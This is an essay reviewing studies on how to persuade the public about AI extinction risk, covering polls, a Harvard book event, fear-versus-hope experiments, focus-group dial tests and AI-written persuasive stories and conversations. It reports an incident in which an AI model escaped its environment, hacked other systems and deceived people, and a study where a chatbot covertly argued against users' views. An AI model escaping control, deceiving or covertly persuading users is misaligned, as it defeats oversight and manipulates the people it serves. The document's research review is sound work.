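In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimates, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The sample was small, and the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a clear reversal.

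Leaving objections out would work only as long as the audience heard them from nobody else, and people who later discover that an advocate withheld them may trust the advocate less. One reader of Grace's post suggested following every counterargument with a reply. The Harvard event was close to this, because Soares was there to answer the objections Kestin raised, and estimates still went up.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. People using buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made small answers seem more acceptable. If the answer format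 can affect estimates in these ways, an average shift of one point is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising estimates, which is surprising given how often campaigners rely on it. A reader pointed out that the text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. For many participants, the experts' figure was a reason to worry less. Campaigners who quote surveys of AI researchers could easily have the same effect without knowing it.

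### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson's pilot study has the most impressive percentages of the four studies. Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that AI safety needs a mass movement, and he wanted to find out which explanations would help build one. He recruited 80 people through Prolific and 20 friends and relatives, and assigned each to one of four texts. The first summarized the views of worried experts, and the second explained how an AI can take its goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that have learned to avoid getting caught.

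People took three minutes on average to finish the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the reading made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said it made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is very open to influence.

He had asked people only whether the text changed their concern, not how concerned they were before reading it, and people are bad at answering that kind of question. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often answer with their current opinion instead of how much it has changed. In one of their experiments, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference.

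Graham and Coppock also compared people who had read about the accusation with a random group who had not. Reading about it lowered support for Cornish by two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans. It made almost no difference among Democrats, presumably because few of them would have supported Cornish anyway. Yet in the self-reports, Democrats had described a larger effect than Republicans had.

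A reader who was already worried about AI could have ticked "much more concerned" just to express that worry, since Wilson gave them nowhere else to do so. When Graham and Coppock let people state their opinion first, the proportion reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. Wilson's answer options also leaned towards greater concern, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less".

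Wilson cites an effect size of 0.228, which he describes as a moderate impact on concern. The statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much results differed between the four texts. It would be zero if all four had caused the same amount of concern, however great, so it can't show that reading them had an effect. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

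The Existential Risk Observatory avoided Wilson's problem by asking its questions both before and after people read an article about AI and extinction. But one of its main measures is partly a test of memory, because people answered the second time only minutes after reading. They were asked to name three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and were counted as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it higher after reading the article. On average, 40% did so in the first round.

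The researchers also counted any increase in a person's percentage estimate as greater awareness and any decrease as no effect. One of Otto's readers objected that this leaves out people who became less worried. Under the same rule, the main AI Impacts poll would show greater awareness in 20% of participants and no effect on the 15% who moved the other way. The rise in the average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3% is better evidence because an average includes the decreases.

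### The missing comparison group

Average changes can mislead because people change their answers for many reasons. AI Impacts included a dummy argument to see how much they would do so without a good one. It told participants they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then gave them an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The dummy did worse than most of the real arguments at raising estimates, but better than two of them. Participants also rated it the third most compelling. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that they did so because it is a good argument about music. With roughly 45 people per argument, the ranking is unreliable, but it suggests that much of the movement in these polls was noise.

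Noise is a poor explanation for the Harvard result, because a split of 29 up and 6 down would be extremely rare if the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move either way. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that the split is 3,734 times more probable if each change had a 29-in-35 chance of being upward than if both directions were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that the answers rose, but it doesn't give the odds that the event persuaded people, and it can't show whether the cause was Soares's reasoning, the mood in the room or a wish to be polite.

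The average rise of 6.4 points also leaves out 40 people who completed the first survey but not the second, some of whom may have left because they were unimpressed. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points, and if some had lowered theirs, it would have been smaller.

People at the event may have answered out of politeness, since the two people asking the questions had just spent an hour on stage, one of them arguing that everyone will die. Research on whether participants try to please researchers is generally fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This made no detectable difference to the results, and even offering participants money to confirm the hypothesis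 did not change the effects on average. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good study design normally deals with it.

But Mummolo and Peterson studied randomized online experiments, in which participants never meet the researcher and see only one version of the material, so they have to guess what others saw to infer what is being tested. The purpose is obvious to a participant who answers a question about extinction, hears a case for extinction and then gets the same question again. The anonymity of the Harvard poll probably reduced the pressure to agree, and most people there didn't change their answers, so the audience wasn't especially eager to please. Still, if seven or eight of the 29 people whose answers went up were being kind to the speaker, the average effect would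 shrink considerably.

Asking the same question twice can also hide persuasion. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes the concern that people feel pressure to be consistent with their first answer, so someone who has just written 10% may be reluctant to write 30% a few minutes later. It also cites evidence that, in randomized experiments, asking beforehand makes estimates of a message's effect considerably more precise. The Observatory and AI Impacts could therefore have kept their before-and-after questions and given some randomly chosen participants an unrelated article. A later study of emotional tone, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, did include a control group among its 1,200 Americans.

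### Why the numbers differ

Excluding Wilson, whose figures measure something else, the average estimate rose by 6.8 points in the Observatory's first round, 6.4 at Harvard and 1.3 in the main AI Impacts poll. The first two figures are probably similar by coincidence, since the Harvard audience began at about 50%, against 13.5% for the Observatory's participants, and answered in ranges up to 20 points wide. The questions also differed. The Observatory asked about extinction within a century, AI Impacts asked what would happen if humanity built very advanced AI, and the Harvard question assumed that nobody would interfere with the companies.

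Timing does not explain the small AI Impacts effect well. The Observatory began its surveys in the month after ChatGPT came out, when the subject was new to most people, and at Harvard newcomers moved the most, so a later audience might be expected to move less. But when the Observatory asked Americans to name possible causes of extinction, about 12% mentioned AI unprompted in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024, a few months before Grace's post, so the public had not become much more familiar with the idea over that year.

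The material is a better candidate explanation. Existential Risk Observatory's participants saw complete articles and videos, often from outlets they trusted and featuring people they had heard of. In its second report, the Observatory found that longer items and more trusted outlets tended to produce larger gains in awareness, though there were several exceptions and neither was assigned at random. The Harvard audience had an hour with an author who could clear up misunderstandings. People in the AI Impacts polls read an argument written by strangers and could not ask questions. If this explanation is right, a summary of the logic accomplishes little on its own, and people need time and a source they are willing to believe. Attempts to reach reluctant people by shortening the message would then be less likely to work.

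### Unfamiliar people and unwilling people

After many conversations with friends and relatives, Wilson came to believe that people are sceptical about AI risk mostly because they don't understand what the risks are. If so, a good explanation should help. The newcomers at Harvard give this idea some support, since they became much more concerned within an hour and none became less concerned.

However, being new to a subject is different from avoiding it. The 89 people who answered both surveys were ready to listen, including the 15 who had not heard much about AI risk. Harvard (2026) advertised the evening under the book's full title, which ends with "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and told readers that the race to build such AI had put humanity "on the path to extinction". Anyone who found the idea unbearable or absurd could stay at home. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents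 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The respondents' median estimate of the danger was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

The paid participants are closer to the general public, although Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's post, warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated. But these studies used forced exposure, and none of the researchers asked which participants would otherwise have skipped the material. Wilson mentions in passing that the friends and relatives "I could convince to read some of these pieces" seemed strongly influenced. An advocate would most like to know about the people he couldn't convince to read them.

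It is also unclear whether these people need a higher estimate of the risk. Half of the participants in the AI Impacts polls put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 11% or more before reading any argument. One reader suspected that they didn't mean it, because the world would look very different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Either people don't mean these numbers, or they can believe them and carry on as before. In both cases, raising 11% to 12% or even 18% may not change what they do. None of the four projects recorded any later action. The closest measure was the Observatory's question about how likely people were to vote in an imaginary referendum on pausing AI. Answers rose by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after some items, but hardly at all after the two from Fox News.

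Awareness has also grown among people who weren't given articles to read. The proportion of Americans who name AI among three possible causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026, according to Existential Risk Observatory. The group calls this a rough measure because some participants don't take the question seriously. It suspects that the latest rise was caused by faster progress in AI and news over the summer about AI systems going rogue. Such news reaches people who would never go to a lecture on the subject, but two-thirds of those surveyed still didn't mention AI.

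## Fear, hope or both: an experiment with 1,200 Americans

In the summer of 2023, a master's student at the University of Oxford ran an experiment with a control group, which most of these projects lacked. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to the control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. Campaigners often argue about which tone works best, usually from their own experience or from research on health and climate. This experiment compared the tones directly in articles about AI.

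### Three articles about the same danger

All three articles said that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The frightening article covered only these risks. The hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with the risks and ended with those efforts.

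The student wrote all three articles to keep them fairly similar, but they differed in information as well as tone. Readers of the hopeful article learned that people were working on the problem and making some progress. If they answered differently from readers of the frightening one, the cause might be a feeling of hope or the news that something can be done. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that with only one article for each tone, any other feature of an article could also explain the results. The student agreed that there were other differences, which was part of the reason for asking participants what they felt while reading.

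The outcome questions covered four subjects. Participants rated the risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a disaster was within five and ten years. They answered separately for existential risk and for large-scale harm short of it. They said whether they supported a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. They also said how likely they were to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months.

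The student modelled the policy questions on an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities. In that poll, an estimated 70% of American adults favoured such an agency and 21% opposed it, while 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Both proposals had far more supporters than opponents before anyone read the student's articles.

### Four outcomes

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people against 27, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The share who called the risk extremely low was a third as large among readers of the frightening article as in the control group. The article reduced the number of people most likely to dismiss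 the subject, even though it contained nothing reassuring.

All three articles about AI risk increased support for regulation compared with the control group. The hopeful article produced the highest average support, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In the health studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, the gap between fear appeals with and without an efficacy statement was 0.22. This experiment could easily have missed a similar gap, so it gives only weak grounds for choosing the hopeful version.

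Support for a pause rose most after the frightening article. Support was higher among people who felt more afraid and lower among those who felt more hopeful. This would make sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, since reading about promising solutions would make one seem less necessary. Women and older people were also more supportive, as they had been in the Rethink Priorities poll.

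Of the four outcomes, plans to read or talk about AI risk are the closest to the opposite of avoidance. The effects on these plans were small. People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article had significantly stronger intentions than the control group, but the student did not report such a difference for the mixed article. People who reported strong emotions of either kind were more likely to say they would look for information or start a conversation.

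However, nobody checked whether participants did what they said they would. *When Fear Backfires*, a 2025 study of social media, found that frightened people may think a threatening message is worth sharing but not share it. Reading privately is easier than posting in front of friends, so participants in this experiment may not have held back in the same way. The student could easily have checked by putting a link at the end of the survey and recording who opened it.

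The student acknowledged that this was a first study of this kind, finished in one summer, and that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. With at least ten outcome measures and six ways to pair the four groups, there were at least 60 possible comparisons. If the articles had no effect, about three in 60 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. This is a good reason to doubt any single surprising result, but it is a weaker objection to the findings on perceived risk, because every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern.

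### What the mediation analysis can show

The student's claims about why the articles worked come from a mediation analysis, which splits an article's effect into a part that passes through something else, such as fear, and a part that does not. Researchers first estimate how much the article raises fear (*a*). They then estimate how much higher support for a policy is with each extra point of fear among people who read the same article (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, which they attribute to fear, and the rest of the total is the direct effect. If an article raises fear by 2 points and each point goes with 0.3 points more support, the indirect effect is 0.6 points.

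On this analysis, the frightening article raised perceived risk mainly by causing fear, though it lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible. Fear was also associated with support for regulation. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because readers found it more credible and were more inclined to believe that regulation would work. If so, the articles increased support for regulation by similar amounts for different reasons.

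Participants were randomly assigned to read the frightening article, but not to a level of fear, so random assignment protects the estimate of *a* from bias but not the estimate of *b*. Suppose half the participants are worriers, who rate their support for a pause at 6 out of 7 whatever they read, and the other half are calm people, who rate it at 4. Without an article, the worriers rate their fear at 5 and the calm people at 3, and the frightening article adds one point to everyone's fear. The article has not changed anyone's view of the pause. But both among people who read it and among people who did not, an extra point of fear goes with an extra point of support, so the analysis yields a one-point increase in support through fear and a direct effect of minus one point, which cancels it out.

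Researchers could adjust for how anxious people generally are, but not for everything that might make someone both frightened and supportive of regulation. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who already wants AI regulated will probably say that regulation works and find an article supporting it credible. The evidence that the groups differed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why they differed.

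Other research gives more reasons for caution. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis, discusses psychologists who doubt that emotions directly cause behaviour. They think a driver who is frightened while overtaking on a bend learns a rule from the experience and doesn't do it again. A person reading about extinction has had no near miss to learn from. A single rating of fear may also combine different feelings. In a British study of 418 people, described in the press release *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, but those who felt dread were less likely. That study is correlational too, and it measured people's mood at the time, whatever its cause.

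The Rethink Priorities poll gives some support to the link between fear and support for a pause. People who worried more about AI, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely, were more likely to support a pause. The associations with support for regulation were not robust. The poll can't show what caused what either, but it surveyed a different sample, which had read none of the articles.

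### Fear without a remedy

The frightening article offered readers no way to reduce the danger, so the extended parallel process model predicts that they would avoid the subject or play it down. Instead, these readers rated the risk higher and said they were more likely to read and talk about it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, which uses the same model, counts looking for information as a way of dealing with a threat.

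Readers found the frightening article less credible, which the model's defenders could interpret as partial rejection. But people may reasonably trust an article less if it leaves out everything being done about a problem, whether or not it frightens them. The mixed article's results are harder to explain with the model. It combined a threat with a remedy, which should be most effective according to the model, but it did not come first on perceived risk, regulation or the pause.

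The evidence fits the model better on efficacy. The student found that people who believed regulation would work were more likely to support it. This is consistent with *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, which notes that health researchers generally agree that telling people how to face a threat helps.

The experiment is not a strong test of whether fear paralyses people. The model was meant for things a person has to do, such as giving up smoking. Participants here could support a federal agency by ticking a box, which people who feel helpless can do as easily as anyone else. To test for paralysis, a researcher would need to ask participants to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a representative, and count how many in each group did it.

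### Alarm and paralysis

Some advocates think the public has heard too little alarm. One reader of the Oxford results wrote that they would act at once if they saw a snake, but not in response to a superintelligence that takes over the world, although they knew the superintelligence was more dangerous. They wanted research on making fear of AI more emotional and tangible, because they thought people were carrying on blindly and were nowhere near paralysis. The student's findings on perceived risk and the pause lend this view some support.

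Soares, who is often placed on the same side, says that the courage he asks of speakers does not mean causing as much concern as they can. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also describes seeking endorsements for his book through very loose connections, such as a friend's childhood friend whose father was a well-connected economist. Nearly everyone he reached this way thought the issue important or was shocked by it, and most endorsed the book. He couldn't remember any such attempt failing, but he admits that a few probably did. He says his table of attempts soon became disorganized, so failures would have been easy to forget.

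Fear can also make it harder for the public to judge the danger accurately. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. They offered only slightly more when the chance of a shock was 99% than when it was 1%. When the penalty was losing money, their offers depended much more on the odds. A vivid warning about AI might similarly cause about the same worry whether the risk was 1% or 99%. That could help an advocate whose audience would otherwise ignore a small risk, but it would equally help someone raising a false alarm.

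Other advocates fear that alarm makes people give up. *defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects to comparing humanity's position to that of Native Americans, because the comparison presents people as doomed in an encounter they didn't choose, when people are building AI and can steer it. If the public concludes that resistance is futile, it will put less pressure on governments, and oversight will be weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. The Oxford experiment doesn't contradict this, because its frightening article described a possible danger and did not tell readers they had already lost. An advocate can be alarming without being defeatist, so the two sides disagree less than they sometimes appear to.

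Alarm may also lead to the wrong kind of action. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a violent attack in 2026 may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad coalition, which left anxious and angry people without a political movement that suited them. One attacker's behavior is weak evidence of how most people respond to a warning, but the article's point about organization is sensible, because frightened people need something useful to join.

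### Which kind of hope

Advocates of more hopeful messages often want to describe how good life with AI could be, with cures for diseases, abundant food and a personal tutor for every child. They point out that nearly all popular stories about AI are bleak, because conflict holds an audience. They draw partly on climate communication, where the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes warns that people turn away from messages of doom. They also cite health research in which messages about the benefits of exercising or quitting smoking worked better than messages about the harm of not doing so.

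The health research fits this proposal poorly because its messages described the benefits of doing what the speaker recommended. For an advocate of regulation, the equivalent would be a message about what regulation would achieve, such as hospitals using properly tested AI systems. Describing the benefits of AI itself may give people a reason to hurry its development. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause and more likely to oppose regulation. The Oxford experiment doesn't support the proposal either, because its hopeful article was about reducing the risk.

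A hopeful message also needs a believable remedy. In the 1950s, American schools showed children a film in which a cartoon turtle taught them to duck and cover their heads when they saw an atomic flash. The historian Guy Oakes argued that such civil defence was largely meant to keep people feeling that the authorities were in control. Years later, an advocate of civil defence asked people in Baltimore about their local shelter signs, and almost nobody could remember seeing them. The inquiry was informal, and people overlook plenty of signs, but the result is consistent with the idea that empty reassurance teaches people to stop paying attention.

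An advocate who thinks current safety work is failing could not honestly publish the hopeful article. They could still truthfully say that a treaty or a testing law would reduce the danger if governments adopted it, which gives readers a remedy without promising a good outcome.

### Dial tests in the summer of 2026

No later randomized experiment seems to have repeated the student's comparison. The studies in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* used headlines about different topics and did not test tone. The nearest recent evidence is in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message.

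The most successful script began with familiar concerns about jobs and privacy, moved on to catastrophe, and finished with specific government measures. In the first round, it backed its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the grounds that people who run AI companies ought to understand the danger. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

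For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, because a danger that had seemed like guesswork now seemed real. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the risk sounded like science fiction, and participants named films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* in response. This supports advocates who think fear is more useful when it is tied to a particular failure by a particular company.

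It is not an experiment, however. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions. The participants had also agreed to sit in a room and listen. Even genuine horror at the incident may fade by the following week.

In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Fear may therefore be less necessary for winning support for such policies than for convincing people that they are urgent. Some of the measures also appeal for other reasons. Stronger controls on chip exports, for example, appeal to people worried about China.

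Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against safety rules. It made much the same promises that advocates of bright futures recommend, including longer lives, more food and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants did not believe many of these promises. This may be partly because the script was poorly written or because people had just heard the opposing case, but the result suggests that visions of abundance won't automatically reassure a sceptical audience.

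Participants had doubts about the remedies too. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific measures. Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" An explanation of who would inspect the companies, and what would happen to one that refused, might have answered her where a more frightening script would not.

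## Stories and conversations written by AI to make a distant danger feel personal

The focus groups of summer 2026 took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real incident, but few people have personal experience that makes losing control of AI feel close. Generative AI might substitute for that experience by cheaply writing each reader a different story about their own job, town or children. In 2026, researchers published three studies of whether AI-written stories and conversations change what people feel, think or do. The studies dealt with science funding and satellites, climate change, and British petitions on subjects such as asylum and nuclear weapons, so their results apply to AI risk only by analogy.

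### A day without satellites

People who live through extreme weather tend to believe more strongly in climate change, but people can't experience every disaster in time to help prevent it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate such experience with a website where people write a story about their own lives with help from AI.

A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. An AI model uses the answers to write an opening scene in which the event interrupts that person's ordinary life. The model also predicts what would happen to them next and turns the predictions into a plot that the participant doesn't see. The participant continues the story, and when they pause, the system suggests a few words that fit the plot. Early testers objected to suggestions that described their feelings, so the researchers restricted the AI to events and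 surroundings. Participants accepted only about one suggestion in six and supplied most of the emotion themselves.

One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, used a story about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to government training grants. The other, with 894 people, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story related to the subject, and the other used the same website to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then said how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy. The table shows how far the personal stories moved the answers, in standard deviations.

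| | Compared with reading a story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

People who had written about either issue felt closer to it. The gains were mainly at the low end of the scale, where fewer people still felt that the issue had very little to do with them. This is encouraging for anyone trying to reach indifferent people, although those who already felt close to the issue had less room to move up the scale.

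Attitudes changed much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that many people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. But the researchers also replaced their two attitude questions with seven new ones before the satellite experiment. One of the original questions was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about a delayed appointment gives little reason to reconsider that.

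Nobody measured behaviour, and the closest substitute was a set of questions about opposing cuts to satellite security. One asked people how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to vote against a candidate who had made such cuts. Those who wrote the personal story put their willingness at 72, compared with 62 for those who read a story and 58 for those who wrote about something else. They answered within minutes of finishing, and few voters will have to choose a candidate on this issue.

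Some of the participants' complaints would probably also apply to a story about AI. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive criticisms were that the events were implausible, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about extinction would surely attract more such complaints. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Satellites also suit the method unusually well, because people rely on them without noticing, and many participants realised this when they imagined trying to pay by card. A day without card payments is easy to write about, but somebody writing about extinction has to stop before the end or choose a loss of control that leaves them alive to describe it.

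### A letter from a child in 2050

Parents may care more about a distant danger if they imagine it happening to their own child, an idea *The AI Doc* also relied on. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on climate change in a preregistered experiment with American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under.

One group read a plain report on two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Another group read about the same futures in two AI-written letters from a stranger. Parents in a third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture to represent the child, and received AI-written letters in the voice of that child as an adult. In the good future, the child has married under newly grown trees. In the bad one, wildfires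 have destroyed the forest where the wedding was planned.

The letters increased empathy for people living in 2050. Parents who read the report averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.9 for those who read the stranger's letters and 5.8 for those who read their child's. Support for the policies was almost identical in all three groups, between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees, and 46.4% of the report group did so, compared with 50.0% of the stranger group and 50.6% of the child group. These differences in donations could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the child's letters on donations, which might be anything from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10, but there is no sign that the family link added anything.

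This may be partly because the child's letters were barely personalized. They matched the stranger's almost word for word, with a name, a city, a wedding and a few words of affection added. Empathy was also nearly the only feeling that increased. Parents who read letters were no more afraid, hopeful, guilty or motivated to act than those who read the report, and they didn't find the future more vivid. A modest increase in empathy was evidently not enough, but a letter that frightened people might have had a different effect.

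The letters also made the good future seem less likely than the report did (4.3 out of 7 for the stranger's letter and 4.4 for the child's, compared with 4.7). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, such letters could undermine campaigns, because people who doubt that a good outcome is possible have less reason to work for it.

The most interesting figures on avoidance concern the parents excluded from the analysis. Participants had to click to open each future, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not open both, as they had said they would. This removed nearly a third of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, leaving 659 in the report group, 515 in the group with letters from a stranger and 480 in the group with letters from their child. If the groups began at equal size, about 18% of the report group failed to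 open both futures, compared with 36% and 41% of the letter groups. The letters were much longer than the report, so the extra effort may explain the difference as well as discomfort does. Whatever the reason, the letters were meant to draw people in but seem to have lost more parents than the report did.

The exclusions also make the groups harder to compare. Parents who persisted with two long letters were probably more interested in the subject than the average person who skimmed a list of bullet points. That interest may explain some of the extra empathy, and it makes the lack of a difference in policy support more striking.

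### What personalization adds

Other research on AI-written messages disagrees about whether personal details help. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If a generic message persuaded half its audience, a personalized one would persuade 64%. The paper describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalized its messages, so there was little evidence on which to base a consensus.

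Bad personalization may be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less. A campaign that guesses at strangers' lives will often make such mistakes. Even in the satellite experiment, where participants had described themselves, the AI suggested calling an aunt who had died.

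*Sensed but Not Told* also describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and personality of an AI that talked to people about charity. The variations affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect what they gave, a result similar to that of the climate letters.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The best evidence on whether talking with AI leads people to act comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, AI models talked with 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes each and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization and submitted the form. A control group talked to the AI about a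 neutral subject, such as recycling, before getting the same chance to sign.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The effects were fairly consistent across the eight petitions, one of which was about the risk of nuclear war, the closest subject to existential risk from AI in any of these studies. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the average increase was 19.7 points.

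The second experiment also compared eight strategies. Letting the AI choose freely among all the techniques worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific promises raised it by 20.6. Plain information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points.

Emotional activation and anticipated regret fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points. For emotional activation, the AI used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. For anticipated regret, it led people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Two other strategies fell in the same range. One encouraged people to see themselves as people who act on their values, and the other gave evidence that individual actions make a difference.

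With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of less than four points between any two could easily be due to chance. Emotional appeals therefore worked about as well as the other strategies. Since all eight strategies had large effects, much of the increase probably came from something they shared, such as several minutes of attention to the cause and an explicit request to sign. The researchers can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of what they shared, because they had no group in which the AI asked people to sign without using a strategy.

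Information was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition's aims but the worst for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the strategies' effects on attitudes and on signing, though eight strategies are too few to rule one out. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the two effects are separate, since changes in attitude were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who had.

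This matters for AI because many people already agree with at least some of what campaigners want. In 2023, most American adults favoured a federal agency to regulate AI. The LessWrong reader had been warning their family for a decade, and the family accepted the argument but never called a senator. People like them might respond better to a form they can sign on the spot than to another argument or a sadder story.

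The same comparison may explain why the climate letters raised empathy but not donations. The letters described a future without asking parents to give money, and the offer to donate came at the end of a long survey. In the petition experiments, the AI asked for one specific action and could respond when people hesitated. The two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. A campaign could test it by giving everyone the same story about AI and randomly assigning some people to a conversation that asks them to act.

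Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political actions. In the first experiment, participants could raise money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversation added an average of only 2.3 clicks. It added 8 pence to the average donation. These results give little reason to expect that a short conversation would persuade someone to attend a protest.

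### People who never start the conversation

In all three studies, researchers paid people to read, write or talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey.

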